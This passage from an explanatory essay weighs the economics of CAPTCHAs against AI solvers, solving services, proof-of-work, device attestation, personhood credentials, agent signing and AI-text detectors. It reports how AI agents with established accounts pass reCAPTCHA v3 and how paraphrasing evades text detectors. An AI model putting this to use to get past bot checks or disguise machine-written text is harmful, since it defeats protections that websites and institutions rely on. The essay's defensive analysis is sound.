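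| 2024 | Nguyen and colleagues | CAPTCHAs that also judge behaviour | about $1–$4 | not measured |
| 2026 | Ousat and colleagues | all types the seven services supported | $0.10–$5.00 | 100% on reCAPTCHA v2, 0–63% on reCAPTCHA v3 |

The lowest prices for solving CAPTCHAs have fallen since 2010, but machines have lowered them less than cheap labour did. Solvers' wages fell by more than 90% between 2007 and 2010. In 2023, the software service charged about 16% less than the cheapest human service for reCAPTCHA v2 and about two-thirds less for hCaptcha.

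### The break-even rule

An attack pays when

V > c/p + k

where V is what one success earns, c is the cost of each attempt, p is the share of attempts that pass, and k covers whatever else each success requires, such as a phone number or a payment card. The right-hand side is the cost per success. The break-even cost, above which the attack stops paying, is V.

At $1 per thousand, a human answer costs 0.1 cents. If 87% of answers are right and the service charges for all of them, each correct answer costs about 0.115 cents. Some services charge only for correct answers, so each one costs 0.1 cents.

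Halligan, the solver built around a vision-language model, costs far more. Salman and Bicakci report a cost of $2.40 per 100 "solutions". If that means correct answers, each one costs 2.4 cents. If it means attempts, each correct answer costs about 4 cents, because Halligan passes 60.7% of the time. Either way, Halligan costs more than 20 times as much as a person paid $1 per thousand. Oedipus, a similar solver, costs between $3 and $13 per hundred. Both figures depend on the price of the commercial models these solvers call, so they would fall if an attacker used a cheaper model or ran one on his own computer.

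Whether these costs stop an attack depends on V. In 2010 sellers of Gmail accounts typically asked $8 per thousand, or 0.8 cents each. Paying a person 0.1 cents to solve the CAPTCHA takes an eighth of that and leaves a profit if other costs are low. At Halligan's prices, the seller would lose money on the same account. Spammers who use the accounts themselves can make a similar calculation. Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate that a spam message for medicines earns about $0.00001, though they warned that it came from a single study of a different way of sending spam. At that rate, an account that costs 0.1 cents to open breaks even after 100 messages.

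A concert ticket is worth far more. Suppose a tout can resell one for $50 more than he paid. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, he covers his CAPTCHA costs if one attempt in 50,000 gets him a ticket. At 2.4 cents, he needs about one in 2,000. To stop him with puzzles alone at the lower price, the seller would have to require 50,000 answers per ticket, which would take an honest fan about 167 hours at 12 seconds each. A tout is limited by k, which includes payment cards, accounts and addresses, and by any cap on how many tickets one person can buy.

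The cost of addresses also explains why a pass rate of 1%, which Bursztein and colleagues counted as a break, may be too low for a profitable attack. Many forums blocked an address after five to seven failures, so a solver that rarely passes uses up many addresses. This matters even for a solver that runs on the attacker's own computer, where c is close to zero and almost any pass rate seems profitable by the formula. Suppose a fresh address costs one cent, allows five attempts, and yields at most one account. A solver that passes 30% of the time gets an account from 83% of its addresses, at about 1.2 cents per account. One that passes 1% of the time gets an account from only 5%, at about 20 cents per account. Both solvers would be good enough to buy concert tickets but too expensive to supply Gmail accounts at 0.8 cents each.

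Background scoring raises an attacker's costs by causing some purchased tokens to be rejected. reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle, and Ousat and colleagues counted one of its tokens as accepted if Google scored it above 0.5. Three of the seven services never got a token accepted. The best succeeded 63% of the time. Its list price is $1.80 to $3.00 per thousand tokens, so an attacker who also pays for rejected tokens spends about $3 to $5 per thousand accepted ones.

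An AI agent did better than the services when it used a browser signed in to a Google account with a history of ordinary use. In 100 attempts with each combination of agent and model, every completed log-in passed reCAPTCHA v3. A newly created account did not work. The attacker's main extra cost is then the account, which he can reuse. An established account that cost $5 would add half a cent to each log-in if it lasted for 1,000 log-ins, but 50 cents if Google blocked it after ten. Ousat and colleagues did not price such accounts or test how long one would last in a large attack.

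### Charging in computer time

A website can also make each attempt take computer time, without giving people a puzzle. In a proof-of-work scheme, the visitor's computer must do a moderately hard calculation whose result is easy to check. Dwork and Naor proposed this for e-mail in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), four years before Naor's manuscript on tests that only humans pass. Each message would carry the result of such a calculation. Someone who sent a few messages a day would hardly notice the work, but a spammer would need a great deal of computer time.

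Laurie and Clayton objected in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They estimated how hard a proof-of-work calculation would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers used hijacked computers, and got similar answers. Data from a large internet provider showed that calculations this hard would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending as much e-mail as they did.

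The same problem arises on websites. Suppose an attacker rents a processor for 4 cents an hour. A calculation that takes one second then costs him about a thousandth of a cent, roughly a hundredth of the price of a human answer. To cost him a tenth of a cent, the calculation would have to take 90 seconds, and longer on an honest visitor's old phone. Each time a website doubles the attacker's work, it doubles the honest visitor's as well, so making proof-of-work harder doesn't favor the defender the way lengthening a cryptographic key does. The scheme relies on attackers making far more attempts than honest visitors.

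AI companies' crawlers, which copy pages in bulk, make far more attempts, and each page is worth very little to the companies. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a proof-of-work filter that several open-source software projects adopted to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. That March, Bart Piotrowski, a system administrator for the GNOME desktop project, reported that over two and a half hours, about 3% of some 81,000 requests had passed Anubis.

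That is a large reduction in load, but it doesn't show that the amount of computation deterred anyone. Many crawlers don't run the scripts on a page, so they would fail any test that requires one, however easy the calculation. The figure also doesn't show how many of the blocked requests came from people. Crawler operators can respond by running the script, and in August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit host for software projects, reported that some crawlers could now solve Anubis's challenges. A visitor who passes also receives a pass for later pages, so a crawler can load many pages after a single calculation.

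### What honest visitors pay

Every CAPTCHA also takes time from people who were never going to attack the website. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) measured this at the University of California, Irvine, by adding reCAPTCHA v2 to the pages where students of one school created accounts and recovered passwords. The students did not know they were in a study. Over about 13 months, more than 3,600 people completed 9,141 tests, which took 3.53 seconds on average. The researchers did not record which visitors saw pictures, so they used Google's totals to estimate that the fastest 80% had only clicked a box. On that assumption, a click averaged 1.85 seconds and a picture test 10.3.

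They then estimated that people worldwide had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion. This is the sum of two parts:

- **Distorted text, 2009 to 2014:** 100 million tests a day at 9.8 seconds each, or 497 million hours.
- **reCAPTCHA v2, from 2014:** 100 million tests a day at 3.53 seconds each, or 322 million hours.

The paper's introduction attributes the whole total to reCAPTCHA v2, but more than 60% of the hours come from the older text version. reCAPTCHA v2 accounts for about $2.4 billion over nine years.

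The daily figure of 100 million is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a 2010 Google page, and the paper treats it as a number of users in one place and a number of tests in another. The paper also assumes the figure stayed constant, although the web grew and reCAPTCHA was on more than 13 million websites by 2023. The true total could be several times larger, or smaller if many of those users never saw a test.

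The average of 3.53 seconds is probably too low for the whole world. The participants were mostly young students with fast connections, the test was on its easy setting, and the researchers removed the few tests that took over a minute. In the earlier online experiment by Searles and colleagues, people took roughly twice as long. If a click took 4 seconds, a picture test took 20, and a fifth of tests still used pictures, the average would be 7.2 seconds and the reCAPTCHA v2 total would be about 660 million hours.

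Converting the hours to dollars adds another assumption, that everyone's time is worth $7.50 an hour. The paper gives this as the US federal minimum wage, which has been $7.25 since 2009. Most of the world earns less, and people may not lose any paid work by waiting a few seconds, so the hours are more informative than the dollars. The paper's estimate that Google could have earned $888 billion from tracking cookies is not credible because it multiplies the lifetime value of a cookie by the number of tests, although one cookie can last through many tests.

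By rough estimates, a CAPTCHA costs an honest visitor more than it costs an attacker. At $7.50 an hour, the 3.53 seconds a visitor spends solving one are worth about 0.7 cents, while an attacker can buy a solution for 0.1 to 0.3 cents. On the paper's assumptions, honest visitors in 2010 spent about $2 million worth of time a day on reCAPTCHA. The entire solving industry, at its estimated capacity of a million answers a day, would have taken in only a few thousand dollars a day at typical prices. This doesn't prove that CAPTCHAs do more harm than good, because these figures don't count the attacks that CAPTCHAs deterred.

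A website also loses customers who give up on the CAPTCHA. If one customer in 200 leaves and each is worth $10, the CAPTCHA costs the business 5 cents per customer, about 50 times what an attacker pays for an answer.

### A cheap filter or an obsolete one?

The case for keeping CAPTCHAs is that many attacks earn almost nothing per attempt. A spam comment on a blog that hardly anyone reads may be worth less than a tenth of a cent, so Motoyama and colleagues thought a CAPTCHA alone might protect such a site. They also found that five to ten of Mr. E's thousands of customers generated 75% of his traffic. This would make sense if only the most efficient attackers could afford to buy answers in bulk, although many ordinary businesses also depend on a few large customers.

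CAPTCHAs still offer some protection because some solving services and AI agents don't handle them all. Only two of the seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested sold answers for hCaptcha, and the cheapest was not one of them. Among ready-made AI agents, Manus failed all 20 attempts at each defence, and Perplexity's browser Comet refused to fill in the log-in forms. An attacker therefore has to choose a suitable tool and set it up, which may be too much trouble for a low-value target.

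The case against CAPTCHAs is strongest for hard puzzles. Jin and colleagues found that hCaptcha's difficulty setting had little effect on how quickly or how often the services solved it. In the 2026 tests by Ousat and colleagues, the hard setting reduced one service's success from 100% to 58%, but the other still passed every time, at a list price of about $2 per thousand. Attackers can use the second service, so a harder setting mostly adds to the burden on the website's visitors.

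Setting up an attack has also become easier. OpenBullet 2, a free program that attackers use to try stolen passwords on many websites, has built-in connections to solving services. Ousat and colleagues cite the security company Kasada, which infiltrated 22 groups that carry out such attacks and found that 65% of the attacks used solving services and rented home internet addresses. Kasada sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary defences fail. But a working password for a shop or a bank can be worth far more than a fraction of a cent, so attackers have good reason to pay for solving services.

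An easy CAPTCHA that barely inconveniences honest visitors can still be worthwhile on websites where a successful attack earns less than about a tenth of a cent. A hard CAPTCHA is difficult to justify almost anywhere, because it takes more of visitors' time without reliably raising the price attackers pay for an answer.

Where passing a CAPTCHA is worth more to an attacker, Motoyama and colleagues suggest starting with a CAPTCHA and adding a more expensive check, such as a text message to a phone, just before the attacker would break even. By their figures, an e-mail provider could let a new account send almost 100 messages before asking for a phone number, so most honest users would not face the check on their first day. After Google began asking for phone checks on repeated sign-ups from one address, Gmail accounts went from $8 per thousand to being hard to buy at any price. A ticket seller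 has to make the expensive check before the first sale, because a tout can profit from a single ticket.

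## Can proof of a device or an identity replace a test of ability?

The puzzles described so far test an ability. An attacker can train a program to have that ability, then copy the program at almost no cost. A website can instead test whether a visitor has something, such as a secret key, a certified phone, or a credential that an issuer gives each person only once.

A program can't obtain a secret key by learning. In a typical test, the website sends a random number, the visitor's device signs it with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. No known method lets an attacker forge the next signature, even after recording a million of them, and the designer can lengthen the key if computers get faster. Key length gives tests of possession the security parameter that CAPTCHAs lack.

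However, the key's owner can sell it, rent it out, or let a program use it, and a thief can steal it. A longer key makes none of this harder. Protection depends on how scarce keys are and whether anyone counts how often each holder uses one.

### Vouching for a device

An attestation is a cryptographic statement that vouches for a user or a machine. Apple's 2022 developer session *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens* presented one that iPhones and Macs can obtain in the background. According to a transcript on Nonstrict's website, it works roughly as follows.

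1. The device requests a page, and the website replies with a challenge that names a token issuer it trusts.
2. The device disguises ("blinds") its request for a token and sends it to Apple's attester.
3. The attester checks that the device is genuine, using certificates in a protected part of its hardware, and that the user's iCloud account is in good standing. It can also limit how many tokens each device gets.
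4. The issuer signs the disguised request.
5. The device removes the disguise and gives the signed token to the website.

The disguise relies on a blind signature. In a common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e, then to the power d, and taking the remainder after dividing by N gives back the original number. The device turns the challenge into a number m, picks a random number r, and sends m·rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ·r. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, which is a valid signature on m even though the issuer never saw m.

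Fastly's *Private Access Tokens* explains that the website therefore learns only that some valid device is visiting, and the issuer learns only that it has issued a token to some valid device. The tokens follow Privacy Pass, an architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to the blog Educated Guesswork, visitors originally earned Privacy Pass tokens by solving a CAPTCHA. Apple kept the anonymous token but replaced the puzzle with a check of the device.

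A token proves that a genuine Apple device with an acceptable account asked for it. None of the five steps requires a person, so a script that operates a Mac's browser should get a token as easily as the Mac's owner. Attackers are limited by the supply of devices and accounts, and the cost of that supply depends heavily on how many tokens each device can get. A developer reported on an Apple forum that a device seemed to supply only one token a minute, though this was one person's observation of a prototype.

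Suppose an attacker buys a used phone for $50 and can use it for 30 days before it is blocked. At one token a minute, the phone yields 43,200 tokens at about 0.12 cents each, roughly the price of a human CAPTCHA answer. At ten tokens a day, it yields 300 tokens at about 17 cents each. By the break-even rule, the higher price would make it unprofitable to sell e-mail accounts at 0.8 cents each, but would barely affect a ticket tout who makes $50 on a ticket.

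A stricter token limit raises the attacker's cost without blocking honest visitors who stay below it. But the limit must be high enough for the busiest device that honest visitors use, and a public library computer may need far more than ten tokens a day.

### Google's phone check

Google announced a more visible check in April 2026. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a challenge in which the visitor scans a QR code. Zhen, a product manager at Google, claims that the challenge proves "human presence" and will make automated fraud "economically unviable".

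Google Cloud's *Select challenge types* describes a check in which the browser displays the code and the visitor scans it with a phone. The phone then performs the verification in its trusted execution environment, an area of the processor protected from the phone's other software. Android users press "Confirm verification" and then "Done", while iPhone users press only "Done". Financial Express' *Google QR CAPTCHA controversy explained* reports that the check establishes whether an Android phone is genuine, unmodified and certified by Google.

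These steps support the claim about cost better than the claim about human presence. They show that an approved phone took part, but not that a person used it, because a machine can press a button. An attacker's program could also send the code to a worker elsewhere, as solving services already do with CAPTCHAs. Google's instructions include no step that confirms the phone and the computer are in the same place, although the software might check this in the background.

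Google's documentation claims only that moving verification to a phone makes large-scale attacks harder. This is plausible because Google could count how often each phone is used and notice one that approved hundreds of log-ins an hour, so an attacker would need many phones. Little public evidence exists on what such a phone farm would charge, so nobody can yet say which kinds of fraud the check would make unprofitable.

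The check also still had limited availability in the summer of 2026. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list it as a preview on 24 July, and according to Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies*, website owners must ask Google to add them to an allowlist before using it.

Google is also still developing tests of ability. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA*, reports that the company is testing a challenge in which visitors wave or make other gestures at a webcam. A program could learn to pass this by generating convincing video of a hand, just as programs learned to read distorted words.

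### One credential per person

It is easier for an attacker to buy a thousand phones than to pass as a thousand people. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without revealing who. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

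A personhood credential must meet two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can link a person's activity on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

To enrol, a person gives the issuer evidence that they exist and have not enrolled before. The evidence might be a passport, an iris scan, or the word of people the issuer already trusts. But many people have no passport, biometric checks involve sensitive data, and someone with several separate circles of friends might get several credentials. If the issuer accepts the evidence, the person's device creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list.

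When a website later requires proof of personhood, the device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it shows that the device holds a secret key matching a public key on the issuer's list, without revealing which public key.

The website also needs to know whether the same person has already signed up. The device therefore computes a number called a nullifier, for instance

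n = H(k, s)

where k is the secret key, s is the website's name, and H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The zero-knowledge proof also confirms that the device used the right key. If the same person returns to the same website, n is the same, and the website can refuse a second account. On another website s is different, so n is different too, and the two websites can't tell that the numbers belong to one person.

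Personhood credentials make suspensions more effective because a bot operator who loses an account needs another person to open a new one, instead of the new e-mail address and CAPTCHA answer that are enough today.

### What it would cost to hire the people

Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 accounts. If a CAPTCHA is the only obstacle, 10,000 answers cost about $10, and one worker can supply them in about 33 hours. Suppose instead that the website requires a personhood credential, accepts three issuers, and allows one account per credential. A person enrolled with all three can open three accounts, so the attacker needs at least 3,334 people. If each of them rented out all three credentials for $15 in total, the accounts would cost about $50,000, or $5 each.

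The $15 is only an illustration, and the true price might be much lower. Adler and colleagues argue that a limited supply would make credentials expensive, because people would be reluctant to sell the only one they could get from an issuer. But unlinkability weakens this argument, because somebody who rents out a credential for one social network gives up only an account on that network and can still use the credential everywhere else. Apple's attester could detect a device that asks for too many tokens, but an issuer that follows the 2024 proposal learns nothing when a credential is used, so it could not detect a person who rents out access to a hundred websites.

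Adler and colleagues foresee some of this trade. If a website lets each credential verify any number of accounts, they expect "authentication farms", where people pass the checks and then hand the accounts to AI systems. They propose limiting how many accounts each credential can verify, and having credentials expire or require holders to prove possession again. Short expiry dates would force attackers to keep paying the people they hired, but would also make honest holders renew more often.

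People already buy and sell older forms of proof. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. They also report that criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their passports. Phone checks once made Gmail accounts scarce, but virtual numbers have since made a phone number weaker evidence that somebody has a phone. Passports are harder to obtain in bulk, so the price of a credential based on them should fall less.

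Even a credential that nobody sells does not show that a person is present, because its holder can give it to an AI agent and the website will receive the same proof.

### People without an approved device or document

Critics' main objection to Google's phone check is that it shuts people out. IT-Administrator's *reCAPTCHA per QR-Code und Google-Pflicht* points out that the check requires Google Play Services, which many Huawei phones and privacy-focused versions of Android lack. It adds that such phones are common in parts of eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA* mentions people who don't own a smartphone or don't have theirs with them. According to CyberInsider, the storage company MEGA warned that users without a "certified device" could no longer verify themselves with the QR code.

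Google calls the check experimental on its help page and offers picture and sound puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. That answers part of the objection for most people, but it also gives attackers a way around the phone. If a bot can click the button for a picture puzzle, the attacker can buy the answer for a tenth of a cent, and the cost of phones no longer matters. A website that removes the puzzles raises the attacker's costs but also shuts out more honest visitors.

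A website could keep the puzzles but restrict visitors who use them, for instance by letting them send fewer messages a day until their accounts are older. This would reduce the harm from bots without excluding anyone completely, though people with unapproved phones would still get worse service.

Personhood credentials have a similar problem on a larger scale. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document. They suggest that websites require credentials only for additional features, and that issuers accept several kinds of evidence. They also cite a figure of 3.3 billion people without a digital identity for online transactions, so a credential that was easier to obtain could also include some people who are now excluded.

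### Who issues the proof

A website that relies on device attestation lets a few companies decide which devices qualify. Makers of alternative phone software can't fix this themselves, however secure their software is, because the website checks for a statement from Google or Apple. The IETF's document on Privacy Pass lists centralization and discriminatory treatment among the issues to consider when deploying it.

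Governments would have similar power if they issued personhood credentials. A hostile government could deny them to dissidents. Any issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and cryptographic checks would not detect them because they would be mathematically valid.

Adler and colleagues' main answer is to have several issuers, with independent audits. People who distrusted one issuer could then use another, and losing a credential would matter less. But every extra issuer a website accepts gives each person, including an attacker's hired accomplices, one more credential, so a website that accepts 20 issuers lets the attacker open 20 accounts per person. Adler and colleagues accept this and argue that a small number above one is tolerable. A website could also choose issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

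### What happens to anonymity

Websites can use blind signatures and nullifiers to enforce a limit without learning anyone's name. This is a good answer to the fear that proof of personhood will reveal who someone is, and it is more private than asking for a phone number or a photograph of a driving licence.

But the reply applies only to systems that use these methods. In the announcement, Zhen does not promise unlinkability for Google's check and describes "connecting agent and human identities to better understand risk and trust" as part of the service. CommentCaMarche reports that specialists fear the phone's technical details could indirectly identify its owner.

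Even with unlinkable credentials, websites can recognise people by their browsers, and a dishonest website could ask visitors to upload an identity card on the pretext of renewing a credential. IT-Administrator warns that once people get used to scanning a QR code to enter a website, criminals can show them false ones. People may also speak less freely if they merely suspect that somebody can trace them.

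Anonymity also makes it harder to replace a lost key. If an issuer keeps no link between people and their keys, it can't tell which key to cancel when somebody reports one lost. If it issues a replacement anyway, that person may have two. Adler and colleagues suggest making keys expire quickly, so that the old one soon stops working, or letting holders recover the old one with backup codes and hardware tokens.

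### Who answers for an agent?

Suppose a fan asks an AI agent to buy two concert tickets, while a tout pays 50 people to buy 200. A test that perfectly distinguished humans from machines would block the fan's agent and admit the tout's buyers. The ticket seller wants to limit how many tickets each buyer gets and to refuse buyers who break the rules. To do this, it needs to know who is responsible for each request, whether a person or a program submits it.

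Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, lets a website verify which company runs an agent. The company creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key. The agent signs its requests, and the website checks the signature and applies whatever rule it has for that company. Browserbase's *The CAPTCHA arms race* presents this as a change from testing what a browser can do to verifying its identity. Browserbase sells browsers for AI agents, so it benefits if websites admit those agents. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか* (2026) describes the aim as separating anonymous automation from agents that a trusted provider runs.

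A valid signature proves that the request came from somebody who controls the company's key, but not that the company is honest or that a real customer gave the order. Keys cost nothing to create, so reputation is the scarce resource. An attacker who can't build a reputation could use a respected provider's by opening an account there, perhaps with a stolen payment card, and sending abusive requests under the provider's name. The provider would then have to police its customers, or websites would block the honest ones along with the attacker.

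Financial Express reports a complaint that this lets agents from large companies through while people with unapproved phones face challenges. A signature doesn't guarantee entry in Google's system, since Zhen says websites can allow or block agents according to their identity and risk. But a shop has a commercial reason to admit a well-known shopping agent, and much less reason to investigate an unfamiliar one. Small developers could therefore face the same difficulty as owners of uncertified phones.

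Unlike the provider's signature, a personhood credential could let an agent show that a person stands behind it, without revealing the person's name. If the same person sent ten agents, all ten would have the same nullifier on that website, so the ticket limit would still apply. If one of them broke the rules, the website could suspend the person's right to send more. Adler and colleagues also expect that once honest users routinely verified their agents, refusing to verify would look suspicious.

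Somebody who loses money to an agent may want to sue its user, but a court needs the user's legal identity, which a personhood credential deliberately hides. A website can require different proof depending on what is at stake: a provider's signature to read a page, a personhood credential to buy a limited number of tickets, and proof of legal identity to borrow money.

Some websites still need to know whether a person is taking part. A dating site may ban members from using AI agents to write their messages, but a member can sign up with a valid credential and then hand the account to an agent. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours. But an agent could be active only during normal hours, so the site is again relying on a difference in behaviour that a program can learn to imitate.

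## Is detecting AI-written text the same contest?

A dating site that bans AI-written messages could also examine the messages themselves. Schools and publishers already do this with detectors, programs that estimate whether an AI model wrote a text. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which sets a task that machines fail, a detector measures statistical differences between people's writing habits and models' habits, such as how often each uses the word "crucial" or ends an article on a vaguely optimistic note. A model may show these differences even if it is able to write as people do.

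Much of this difference comes from training. Developers first train a base model to continue existing text, then train it to follow instructions. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, rate the output of base models as mostly human. The detectors therefore seem to respond to habits that models acquire in the later training, which developers can change.

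More training can also shrink the gap. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with writing degrees disliked passages that a detector scored as AI-written. Before the researchers trained the models on authors' books, clichés and similar features explained about 16% of the link between the detector's scores and readers' dislike. Afterwards, they explained 1%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers infer that the training removed some signs of machine writing rather than hiding them, though the evidence is indirect.

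### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the size of the difference limits how well any detector can do:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

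TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sources differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a model's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. TV is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The bound follows from this definition. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of human texts, it catches at most 11% of AI texts. A graph of the highest possible catch rate against the false-alarm rate starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there, and the area under it is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

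If a certain turn of phrase appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and the sentences don't otherwise differ, the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.1. A detector given only one sentence then can't have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.

However, few detectors have to judge a single sentence. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that longer samples make detection possible if any difference between human and AI text remains. In 100 independent sentences, the phrase appears about 55 times if a model wrote them and 45 times if a person did, with a standard deviation of about 5 each. The AI sample has the higher count about 92% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

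The number of sentences a detector needs grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text, so halving TV roughly quadruples that number. The same rule applies to repeated CAPTCHAs, but each extra puzzle takes more of the visitor's time, whereas a long essay already contains many sentences to test.

An AUROC of 0.92 may still be too low to justify accusing anyone. If the detector in this example is set to flag only about 1% of human texts, it catches about 38% of AI texts. It would catch about 95% if each text had 400 sentences, but at 20 words a sentence that is 8,000 words, far more than most students write for one assignment.

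Chakraborty and colleagues also tested real detectors on text from the models of the time. The AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the samples grew longer. In another test, they gave a simple classifier two passages at once instead of one, and the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

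Real sentences are not independent, because one author writes them all, often about one topic. Suppose that half of human writers use the phrase in 35% of their sentences and the other half in 55%, so the average is still 45%. Given enough text, a detector can always distinguish the lighter users from a model, but never the heavier users, so the AUROC stays below 0.75 however long the texts are. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to sentences that depend on one another within a topic, and found that a detector needs more sentences but can still succeed with enough of them. However, an author's habits carry over from one topic to the next.

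Real detectors combine many signs, so they may be able to use other signs to tell the heavier users from a model. Experiments would be needed to find out how well they do this.

### Expert readers and commercial detectors

People can detect AI-written text well if they know what to look for. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 articles from American publications and had models write 150 more with the same titles. Four readers who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an AI article that they took for human.

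The five readers varied widely in accuracy. One caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, then a new OpenAI model, and none after the researchers told the model to write more like a person. Another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in that last batch. The readers' combined vote still caught all 30 AI articles in the batch, while GPTZero caught 47% and Binoculars, an open detector, caught 7%. The readers earned $2 per article, so five opinions cost at least $10. A prize jury could afford that, but a website with millions of reviews could not.

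Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial detectors on a larger scale. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four models write a matching passage for each. With the threshold set halfway along each detector's scale, the results were as follows:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
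|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| Open-source detector trained on GPT-2 text | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The last detector misses little only because it flags almost everything.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should set a cap on false alarms and choose the detector that misses the least AI text under that cap. Even with a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of passages from most of the models. But 1,992 human passages are too few to verify a rate of 0.01%, which would produce an average of only 0.2 false alarms. Even if the detector raised none, its true rate could be up to about 0.15%.

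### The models of 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, repeated the exercise with the detectors available in June 2026 and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, short-fiction writers and scientists. Each model wrote two sets of passages. For the first, it followed a short instruction such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For the second, it read five passages by one of the authors and imitated the style.

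| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

The detectors still caught nearly everything the newer models wrote in their usual style, but they missed a tenth or more of the text when the models had five sample passages to imitate. Epoch counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss. If Epoch had counted it as a catch, Pangram would have missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%. Scientific prose may be harder to classify because its conventions leave both people and models less room for habits of their own.

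General models can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI wrote it, without special training for the task. On 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, a commercial detector. Among 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which has an interest in the result, although the study mostly shows that its product has new competitors.

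Russell and colleagues had tried much the same thing with GPT-4o in early 2025, and it caught only 7% of the humanized articles. The 2026 study tested whether models could tell who had written a text's prose and who had supplied its ideas. On prose, the same model family was right 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated with general ability at 0.94. AI progress helps people who write CAPTCHA solvers and does little for the websites they attack, but in detecting AI-written text it helps the defender too.

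The models did worst on texts in which a person had the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose. Even the best models judged the prose correctly only about 80% of the time. Some of these errors depend on how AI prose is defined. The benchmarks count any AI-edited text as AI prose, but in the most lightly edited version of one collection, the AI had changed a median of 2% of the words. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which a visitor either solved or didn't, a text can be partly human, and institutions disagree about how much AI help is too much.

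### Writers who try to escape

Most of these tests used text that nobody had disguised. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues tested detectors, now out of date, on AI-written articles that a second model had paraphrased several times. One detector had caught every article before paraphrasing, while flagging 1% of human ones, but caught only 60% afterward. The AUROC of another type fell from 0.965 to 0.252, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means it usually scored the paraphrased articles as more human than the human-written ones.

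More recent results are mixed. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that two open detectors catch 91–94% of text straight from a model but only 15–31% of human text that a model has rewritten. Plain paraphrasing can make a text easier for one of them to flag, but paraphrasing guided by a detector gets past even robust detectors.

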